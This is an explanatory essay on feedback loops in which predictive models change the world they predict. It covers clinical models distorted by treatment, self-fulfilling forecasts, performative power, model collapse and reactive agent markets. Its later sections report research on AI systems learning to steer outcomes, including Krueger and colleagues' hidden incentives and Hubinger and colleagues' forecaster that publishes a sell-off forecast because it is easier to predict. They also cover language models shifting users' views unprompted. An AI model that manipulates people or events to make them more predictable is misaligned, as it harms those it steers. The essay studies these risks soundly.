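A hospital that mistakes an apparent failure for a real one will probably retrain its model, and treatment can then distort the model's predictions, as restocking did in the shop. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 150 flagged patients has a 53% risk without treatment and a 27% risk with it. Unless the records show who received treatment, the retrained model will predict a 27% risk, and staff will take this to be the risk without treatment.

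If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it will now stop treating this group. Among the next 1,000 patients, 80 from this group will deteriorate instead of 40. The next retraining will bring the warnings back, so they could alternate as the swimming pool's forecasts did.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining with the records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care. In the next period, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on the model's warnings. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each retraining, they reset the model's threshold to keep its sensitivity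 at 90%, so any damage had to appear as more false alarms (lower specificity).

In the final version of the study, published in 2023, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*. In the earlier version, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a 39% loss, when only 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death. The retrained model would flag 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56.

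This effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain much of it. The simulation also assumes that staff neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe, and that those patients die. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, and that it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%. Staff would prevent 5% of the 90 flagged deaths, which is four or five, but neglect would cause about as many among the 450 patients correctly rated as safe. Because these new deaths are among patients who look healthy, a model must flag many more people to catch 90% of deaths.

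Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms the model even without neglect, but the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 includes the effect of neglect. Specificity also varied a lot between periods, so the average over all rounds is a better guide. It fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and to 0.41 when 50% did. Most of the damage came in the first one or two rounds, and then performance roughly levelled off.

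The simulation also tested two remedies. One gives the model an extra input showing whether staff have acted on a prediction for the patient, and the other removes patients for whom they have from the training data. Both recovered some of the lost accuracy, but neither fully restored the specificity. Both require a record of which warnings staff acted on. Without that record, a hospital might have to remove every patient the model had flagged from the training data, including most of those who had the outcome the model is meant to predict.

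### Effects on other models

The altered records can harm models the hospital hasn't built yet. In their second scenario, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often precedes death in intensive care. Preventing the injury also prevents some of the deaths. A developer who later builds a model to predict death will find patients who had dangerous signs but survived, with nothing in the records to explain why.

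Of 1,074 deaths in the later model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. The simulation changed 18 of these deaths to survivals when 5% of the first model's correct warnings were effective, and 185 when half were. The later model's specificity was 8% lower in the first case (0.58 instead of 0.63) and about 15% lower in the second (0.54). The first model can cause this damage without becoming less accurate itself. The later model's AUROC fell by at most 4%, from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who checked only AUROC would probably miss the damage.

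In the third scenario, staff used two models together, one for kidney injury and one for death. When staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. When staff acted on 10% of predictions, about 1% of all predictions became out of date, compared with more than half when they acted on 75%. The share of predictions that were both current and correct fell by between 1% and 28%, depending on the model and on how often staff acted.

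In this third effect, the predictions in use really do fail, but the models themselves may be as good as ever. Vaid and colleagues recommend making new predictions after each change in treatment, which would avoid most of the failure. Their measure may exaggerate the loss because it counts every outdated prediction as wrong, even if it later comes true.

Some medical models estimate things that treatment can't change. ADNEX, for example, estimates whether a tumour is already malignant. Vaid and colleagues note that treatment can't make such diagnostic models look wrong by preventing the outcome they predict. These models can still harm later ones, however. If a diagnostic model gets the sickest patients treated first, those patients may do better than their condition would suggest, and a model trained on their records will underestimate how dangerous the condition is.

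### Measures that reveal the loop

A hospital's records can also make a model look better than it is. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a loop in which false alarms come true. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. If half of the 70 false alarms in the worked example came true and the staff prevented nothing, the recorded positive predictive value would rise from 53% to 77% and the sensitivity from 80% to 85%. The model would look better because it had harmed people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, 2025) also describes this danger.

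Adam and colleagues used the records of about 31,000 intensive care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. They set a simple model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors (its false positive rate), then repeatedly retrained it on records that counted its false alarms as deaths. They tested each version on separate, unaltered records. The false positive rate kept rising, while the AUROC stayed about the same.

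False alarms recorded as deaths raised many patients' predicted risks together, so more patients crossed the threshold while their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, barely changed. After each retraining, the simulated hospital reset the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 20%. Because it calculated that rate from records containing these errors, the actual rate was above 20%.

The AUROC can reveal the loop in other cases. Adam and colleagues also tested a random forest, a more flexible type of model, on the records in chronological order. With the loop, a version trained on data up to 1997 and never updated had a higher AUROC than one retrained every year. Without the loop, the retrained version did much better.

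A method that works well when outside events change the data can be a poor choice when the model itself changes the data. Frequent retraining helped the admission model in Perth, whose predictions couldn't affect its records. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, retraining only on the past year's data, which adapts fastest to outside changes, was among the worst methods. Removing every flagged patient from the new data worked best of the remedies they tried. The feedback loop was also weaker when doctors relied on their own judgement part of the time. They describe their results as a worst case.

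The false positive rate reveals this loop only if the hospital has records that the model hasn't influenced. In its ordinary records, a false alarm that causes the predicted outcome counts as a correct warning. Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether sensitivity has risen since the model came into use, which can be done with ordinary records. A rise would suggest that predictions are causing the outcome, and a fall, like the one from 80% to 67% in the worked example, would suggest that staff are preventing it.

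The test can miss the two effects because they can cancel each other out. If staff prevented 40 deteriorations and 40 alarms that would otherwise have been false came true, every number in the worked example's table would be the same as if nobody had used the model. An outside shift can also raise or lower sensitivity.

### Evidence from models in use

All the estimates of damage so far come from simulations with invented staff reactions, so they don't show how strong the effects are in practice, and the same is true of the credit-scoring simulation. Field evidence is lacking partly because few developers plan to collect it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

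A study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, gives some idea of how much acting on warnings can change outcomes. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality, adjusted for other differences between patients, was 3.3 percentage points lower (about 19% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours.

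Response times weren't randomly assigned, so the patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways. If the warnings did cause the improvement, and treatment in the worked example were equally effective, it would prevent 15 of the 80 flagged deteriorations instead of 40. The recorded positive predictive value would then fall from 53% to 43%, and sensitivity from 80% to 76%. This apparent failure is noticeable but much smaller than that assumed in many of the simulations.

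In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. The table compares their accuracy before use with their accuracy from the seventh month onwards.

| System | Outcome it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
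| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 to 0.78 | 1.01 to 0.71 | 0.02 to −0.36 |
| B | Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.69 | 0.01 to −0.41 |
| C | A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 to 0.82 | 1.02 to 0.85 | −0.01 to −0.17 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 to 0.79 | 1.03 to 0.89 | 0.00 to −0.19 |

A slope below the ideal of 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients, and an intercept below the ideal of 0 means that its estimates are too high overall. Prevented events would lower both. The changes were largest for systems A and B, which warn staff hours before an event they might be able to prevent. But calibration also worsened, though less, for system C, which predicts a diagnosis that treatment can't undo. So at least part of the decline probably had another cause.

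Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened most when more of the models' input data were missing or late. The decline had no clear association with how often staff acknowledged or overrode the warnings, but this is a poor measure of whether they changed a patient's treatment. The recorded outcome rates varied little, between 8.7% and 9.1% for system A and between 6.4% and 7.0% for system B. Prevention on the scale of the worked example, where it cuts the rate from 10% to 6%, is therefore unlikely unless the number of patients at risk rose at the same time. The study is good evidence that models in use can decline gradually, but it doesn't distinguish apparent failure from real failure.

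SPARRA is the best-documented real case of the risk to future models. This score estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Scotland's public health agency calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use it to plan care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when GPs could already see scores from the third version.

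If high scores led GPs to follow some people more closely, and this kept them out of hospital, the new training data would understate those people's risk without that follow-up. Simply replacing the third version with the fourth could then end the care that had been protecting them.

Liley and colleagues describe this danger but don't measure how far it affected the fourth version. The effect may be modest, since the score doesn't come with a recommended treatment. They also use an earlier estimate that only about 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable, which would limit how much GPs could have changed the records. As a precaution, they suggest giving GPs the higher of the two versions' scores. They found this would make the predictions only slightly less accurate. It would protect people whose risk looks lower only because they received help, but people whose risk has really fallen could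 also keep their old, higher scores.

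## Models that stay accurate by changing the world

The clinical models in the last section could look worse because treatment worked. A model can also harm people and still look as accurate as before, or more so, because the harm brings about the outcomes the model predicted. Its accuracy then gives nobody a reason to investigate.

### Harm that raises accuracy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the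 patients who lose the treatment are those who benefited most from it.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doesn't extend the lives of those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
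| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

The formal result covers a simple setting. Before the model came into use, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and leads doctors to treat one group but not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. Treatment then changes for only one group, so any change in the AUROC comes from that group. Whether the change means harm or benefit depends on the earlier policy and on who gets treated now:

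| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row includes the apparent failures described in the previous section, where treating high-risk patients brought their risk closer to everyone else's.

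If a treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients likely to do well, the AUROC can't fall, however accurate the model was to begin with. In simulations that used no real patients and didn't assume unusually strong treatment effects, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The practice they worry about does exist in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This doesn't show that the scores have harmed anyone.

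Checking calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But a beneficial model would disturb calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if its use has no effect on outcomes, either because it changes nobody's treatment or because the changes make no difference. A hospital that required models to stay calibrated would therefore keep only those that are useless for treatment decisions.

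The proof may not apply to models with more features. The new policy could then help some patients and harm others with the same score, and the model could stay calibrated because the two effects cancel out.

Retraining would also hide the harm. A model retrained on the hospital's new records would correctly predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The new records include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they contain no evidence that radiotherapy could help. The retrained model would be stable, and the hospital would go on withholding a useful treatment.

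Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers in a trial and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance instead.

### Learning and steering

Good calibration can also hide how much influence a forecaster has. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can find forecasts that are calibrated on average however people react, as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits. The arguments from 1954 assumed that a small change in the forecast would not make the outcome jump. Perdomo's proof doesn't need this assumption because the forecaster can choose at random between forecasts.

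In a version of Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster switches at random between 50% and 50.1%, the average forecast is 50.05%, and the event happens 50.05% of the time. The average squared error is about 0.25, no better than for guessing a coin toss. A forecast of 0% would make the chance 1% and reduce the error to 0.01. Yet someone who saw only the calibrated forecasts and their outcomes would conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

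Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means changing the data so that they become easier to predict. If φ is the current model and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average loss on the data that the current model produces, so it measures learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, which is steering.

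The coin that responds to its forecast shows that fitting the existing data and steering the outcome can conflict. Replacing the stable model (θ = 0.25) with the optimal one (θ = 0.33) raises the loss on the existing data from 0.188 to 0.194. Once the new model is in use, the coin becomes more lopsided, which lowers the loss by 0.011 to 0.183, more than making up for the poorer fit.

Stronger feedback makes steering more rewarding. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, derive formulas for the forecast that minimises performative risk when the outcome is yes or no. One of their examples of positive feedback is the placebo effect. Suppose a drug would help 60% of patients if nobody published a forecast, and a published success rate pulls the actual rate towards it, so that

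actual rate = k × forecast + (1 − k) × 60%

A forecast of 60% is correct for every k. It leaves the success rate alone and has an average squared error of 0.24. But it doesn't have the lowest error once k is above zero:

| Feedback strength k | Forecast with the lowest error | Actual success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
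| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

At k = 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is that the drug always works, even though it fails for one patient in five. This change in the world is welcome, but the same formula would push a 40% success rate down to 20%, because the error measure rewards certainty whether the forecast is success or failure.

Steering can be the less disruptive choice. Tsoy and colleagues show that when feedback is self-defeating, a single forecast that accounts for its own influence can be less biased, and change the outcome less, than one that ignores it.

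### Measuring the power to steer

A company can gain from steering only if it can change what people do. Performative power measures this ability. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause with the actions open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, z_f(u) describes what they would do if the company took action f, and "dist" is the distance between the two. E denotes the expected value, which is used because people's behaviour is partly random.

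Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under certain conditions, a company can gain at most a constant times P from steering. If P is zero, the company can only learn. They compare this to the difference between a small firm that must accept the market price and a large one that can set it. In a simple economic model, P is highest for a monopoly and falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, so a second company would usually reduce P by less.

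An antitrust case prompted the best direct measurement of how much the order of search results affects clicks. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the search results pages people saw. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all on Google.

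Moving the top search result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it by 27 percentage points. Also adding ads and shopping boxes increased the loss. On searches that normally show such boxes, the usual first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was second on a page with ads and boxes than when it was first on a page without them.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. If a search engine had ranked the results by predicted clicks, the clicks would have seemed to confirm any of these orders. But Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the others did when placed there, so the original order also reflected real differences in relevance.

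Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use these results to estimate Google's power over a competing website. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those come when the site is one of the top two results. If the site loses about 53% of those clicks when Google moves it down, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

The effect can be much smaller in absolute terms elsewhere. *Performative Power* (2022), which introduced the measure, uses an earlier study of search advertising. In that study, moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the second position's average.

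The Google experiment is strong evidence that ranking changes what people click on, because it randomly assigned the arrangement each person saw. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The experiment also measured only Google's power to steer clicks, not whether Google had used that power to make clicks easier to predict.

### When training rewards a more predictable world

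A system might learn to steer outcomes even if nobody intended it to. Whether it does depends partly on how far into the future accuracy counts in its training. Tsoy and colleagues consider forecasts that are scored before people have had time to react, such as traffic predictions that a service updates constantly. The correct forecast is best if only its own accuracy counts, but if the next forecast's accuracy counts too, a biased first forecast can be better because it makes the next outcome easier to predict.

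In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied self-caused shift, which they call "auto-induced distributional shift", in small simulated systems. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it. They were concerned that a developer who changed the training method might lead the system to act on a hidden incentive, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

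In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess of 0.51 adds about 0.26 to the average squared error now, but removes all the randomness from the other number in the next round.

With ordinary training, the programs almost never guessed high. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The programs then often guessed high, because a copy that happened to do so made its next round easier, so it scored well and the method copied it. High guesses were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

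In a second test, programs repeatedly chose to "cooperate" or "defect" and received a reward after each choice. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next round's reward by a full point. The programs were supposed to maximize only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected, but population-based training again led many to cooperate.

Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, did the same in three of five runs, without any copying between programs. The program usually repeated its last action, so it was often cooperating again when it received the reward for having cooperated before. Its estimates credited that reward to its current choice. A developer can therefore reveal the incentive without adding anything that explicitly looks ahead.

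Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with a recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click on. Showing an article increases the user's interest in that topic, and users who like what they see are more likely to come back. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

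Some of this change would be expected from any recommender that becomes accurate sooner, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low. The simulation had feedback built in, so it can't show how strongly real readers would respond, but it does show that the choice of training method can increase the effect.

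Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program between several copies of the environment, so when a program makes its environment easier to predict, the next program there gets the benefit. Swapping reduced steering almost to the ordinary level in most versions of the two small tests, but it did not work well on the simulated news site. It also requires environments that don't affect each other. A real platform could divide its users into groups, but users in different groups may still talk to each other.

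### Forecasts that select their own future

In these tests, steering benefited the programs in later rounds. A forecaster that takes its own influence into account could benefit from steering even if only one forecast counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses this possibility for advanced language models that predict events in the world. If such a model factored in people's reactions to its forecast, it might search for a self-consistent forecast, which is one that comes true once people have seen it. There may be several of these, as in the bank run example.

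Suppose investors closely follow a model's forecast of the chance that a share price will rise this year. If the model publishes 60%, investors stay calm, and the chance is 60%. If it publishes 5%, they sell, and the chance is 5%. Both forecasts are correct, but the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the second. A model that chose the forecast with the lower expected error would publish 5% and cause the sell-off.

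Investors might all prefer the price to rise, but as Hubinger and colleagues point out, each is still better off selling if the others are going to sell. People also can't always reject a bad future by ignoring the forecast, because the future it describes may look good to them.

This argument describes what could happen and isn't based on observing a model do it. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't assume that models will generally try to maximise their accuracy. A model trained on historical text has never influenced the events in that text, so its training neither rewards nor penalises taking its own influence into account. What it does when people start acting on its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

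Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. The model could predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, with a random draw deciding whether people look at it. It could also predict only past events, which its forecasts can't change. Ideally, training would produce a model that never considers the consequences of its own forecasts, but they know of no reliable way to achieve this. Hiding one model's forecast may not be enough, since people could still act on the forecasts of similar models, so they favour asking the model about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

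### Evidence from language models

Experiments from 2026 show that language models can change people's views and choices even when no one tells them to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people had spoken conversations about feminism with a language model. The researchers told some versions of the model to argue for a particular side. The version that was given no side also shifted opinions, in favour of feminism.

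*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports similar results for public policy and personal finance. Talking to a model changed people's beliefs and choices more than using flip cards did. Steering the model made no significant difference on most measures.

Severe cases seem to be rare in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs or values, or to lead the user to act against those values. The rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. The study assessed this potential from the conversations, so it doesn't show how many users actually changed.

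Developers can also deliberately make a system easier to predict. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training small language models so that forecasts of their failures become more accurate. In one experiment, the forecasts improved in all ten runs, including on prompts from families not used to fit the forecast. This is steering, because the training changed the system being forecast, but the result doesn't show that a forecaster would learn to steer by itself.

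The persuasion experiments show influence, and the simulations by Krueger and colleagues show an incentive, but neither shows a model changing real people because that made them easier to predict. A more direct test would compare two otherwise identical recommenders on separate groups of users. Developers would train one to predict only the next click and select the other for its accuracy over several months. If the second group's choices became more predictable even to an independent model, that would be evidence that selecting for long-term accuracy had rewarded steering users.

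## Language models and agents that learn from a world they have changed

The recommenders in the last section learned from clicks they had helped to cause. Language models can learn from their own effects in three ways. They write web pages that later models train on. Their users adapt to them, and developers then retrain them on what those users do. They also act as agents among people and other programs that respond to them. The evidence is strongest for web pages, because training on model-written text has badly damaged models in experiments, though under conditions that developers can largely avoid. For users and agents, there is good evidence that people respond to the models, but the predictions of harm are based mostly on theory.

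### Web text that later models learn from

When each generation of models trains on text or images made by the one before, the models can lose variety and eventually quality. This is usually called "model collapse."

Rare subjects disappear first. Say a developer trains a model on 100 pages, one of which is about a rare disease. The model then writes 100 new pages, each with a 1% chance of being about that disease. The chance that none of them is about it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new pages, neither it nor any later model can learn about the disease. The chance that the disease has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten. No model in the example is biased against the disease, and its average share over many repetitions stays at 1%, but it vanishes in most repetitions and takes up far too many pages in a few.

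Real training sets are much larger, but the risk depends on the number of pages about a subject, not on the size of the set. A subject with one page has the same 37% risk in a set of a billion pages as in a set of 100. For a subject with 20 pages, the risk in one round is about two in a billion.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a small language model degraded when they repeatedly fine-tuned it on text written by its previous version. It lost rare content first, and later versions produced nonsense. The model degraded much less when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round.

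Later work explored this remedy further, since developers normally keep their old data. In the disease example, the error can be measured as the average squared error in the disease's share of pages. If each model trains only on the latest 100 pages, the error after ten retrainings is about 10.5 times the first model's. If the developer adds the new pages to all the earlier ones, it is about 1.6 times the first model's, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times, however long this continues. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so it can add less error than the last. The original human-written page about the disease also stays in the data, so the disease can't vanish.

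Keeping human data in the training set may not prevent collapse in every kind of model. Bohacek and Farid, in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, found that image generators produced highly distorted pictures after retraining on even small amounts of their own output. The distortion spread to prompts that the retraining hadn't covered, and the models didn't fully recover when retrained on only real images. Models trained on web data also train on other models' output. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* reports that this can teach a model concepts missing from its own training data, but can also make different models perform more alike. The disagreement is partly about terms, because researchers use "model collapse" for anything from slightly slower improvement to complete nonsense.

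How much this matters depends on how much of the web AI has written. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages, and on more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2026 the share was about 10% on .com sites but only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

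The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so roughly one percentage point of the total may be false alarms. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that the web archive it used probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. Developers also select their training data, so it may contain a larger or smaller share of AI text than the web does.

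Suppose each new model adds one unit of error and keeps a fraction s of the previous model's error, where s is the fraction of its training text that AI wrote. The total error then approaches 1/(1 − s), the same sum as for the forced share sales in 1987. That is 1.1 units when s is 10%, 1.5 when it is 35% and 10 when it is 90%. The error grows without limit only when s is 100%. On these assumptions, the proportions of AI text that Bestvater and colleagues found would do modest damage. The damage could be greater for rare subjects, where AI may have written most of the recent pages.

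### Why the best models have kept improving

AI models have kept improving even as AI-generated text has spread. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with results from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated progress. Todd credits four sources of improvement, all of which have kept working: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

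This fits the experiments on collapse, because those experiments trained models on unchecked AI output. Developers can check a model's output before training on it. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 10% of its attempts. If the developer collects 1,000 attempts and keeps only the 100 or so that pass a set of tests, the next model trains on programs that are nearly all correct, although AI wrote all of them. The tests add information from outside the model, as human text does.

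Such checks work best for mathematics and code, where a computer can verify an answer, and less well for history or fiction. A developer who watches only benchmark scores could also miss a loss of rare knowledge or variety. So the continued progress is strong evidence against a general collapse in ability so far, but weaker evidence that nothing has been lost.

### Users who adapt to a system retrained on their behaviour

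Developers also retrain AI systems on how people use them. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, study a simplified mathematical model of this loop, in which users adapt strategically, their prompts don't fully reveal what they want, and the developer retrains "greedily". Greedy retraining means always choosing whatever looks best on the existing data and never trying alternatives to learn from them. Banihashem and colleagues concentrate on the favourable case in which the AI and its users want the same thing, and still find two ways for it to go wrong:

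- The system can settle on an outcome that is worse than another stable outcome it could have reached. This has some chance of happening in every version of the problem they consider.
- The system can deteriorate, ending up strictly worse than it started. This happens only in some versions, but they are more than isolated coincidences.

A hypothetical assistant illustrates how the first failure can persist. Of its users, 70% want summaries of documents and 30% want critiques. The right response is worth one point to a user. Users can type "review this" or write long instructions, but the effort of writing instructions subtracts half a point. If the assistant answers "review this" with a summary, only the users who want critiques have to write instructions, and the average user gets 0.85 points. The average is 0.65 if it answers with a critique, because the larger group then has to write instructions.

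Both conventions are stable. Under the worse one, everyone who types "review this" wants a critique, because people who want something else have learned not to type it. The assistant's recorded accuracy is therefore perfect, and greedy retraining leaves the assistant unchanged.

The assistant could also start with the better convention and later lose it. During exam season, most short requests might come from students who want critiques of their essays. If the developer retrains the assistant on data from those weeks, and the other users switch to long instructions before the next retraining, the worse convention will remain after the exams. To restore the better one, the developer would have to answer some short requests with summaries and wait for users to notice.

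Banihashem and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model, so the results show what can happen but not how often. A failure that could occur in every case may still be very unlikely in most.

*Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* studies strategic classification among people whom a model has already rejected. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, study platforms whose users can leave for a competitor. A music app that suits jazz fans attracts more of them and learns mainly from their choices, so it gets worse for everyone else, who then have even less reason to use it. Narang and colleagues prove that common learning methods can produce models that are arbitrarily bad for the whole population, even when a good model exists. The app's developers would see little sign of this, because the remaining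 users are satisfied.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) measured how people adapt to predictions about themselves. In one experiment, 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The AI didn't exist, and the prediction was always "only Box B" for one group and always "both" for the other.

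Over the five rounds, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the second group, in which 69% of players took both boxes by the last round. Ordinary learning could explain much of this, since Box B was always empty for that group and taking it alone paid nothing. But the experiment shows that a system's accuracy can rise because its users have changed.

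Qiu, He and colleagues looked for a slower effect in records of how people use GPT models. They suspect that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and learn from the beliefs they have reinforced, which would reduce the diversity of people's ideas. They found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. The drops are consistent with this feedback loop, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, which might reduce diversity without changing what anyone believes.

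### Agents among people who respond

An agent that books tickets or sets prices affects people who may never use it, and they respond too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI development is mostly solipsistic, meaning that developers train and test AI as if the world won't react to it. In their opening example, rival booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Each agent does its job well, but hundreds of people can't get a table at restaurants that are fully booked but partly empty.

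They give three reasons why past data can't prepare a system for this. Large-scale use of a capable new agent creates situations that have never existed, so there is no record of how people respond to them. People also change their behavior in response to predictions about them. And their responses can combine in too many ways to model fully.

Trivedi and colleagues call an agent's strategy "self-undermining" if improving it on past data makes it worse in use. Suppose an agent buys concert tickets for most people in a city. It has learned that prices used to fall by $40 in the last hour, so it delays a share w of its purchases until then. Sellers notice the late demand and reduce the discount to $40 × (1 − 0.8w).

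| Purchases delayed | Average saving expected from past sales | Actual average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 | $8 |
| 50% | $20 | $12 |
| 62.5% | $25 | $12.50 |
| 75% | $30 | $12 |
| 100% | $40 | $8 |

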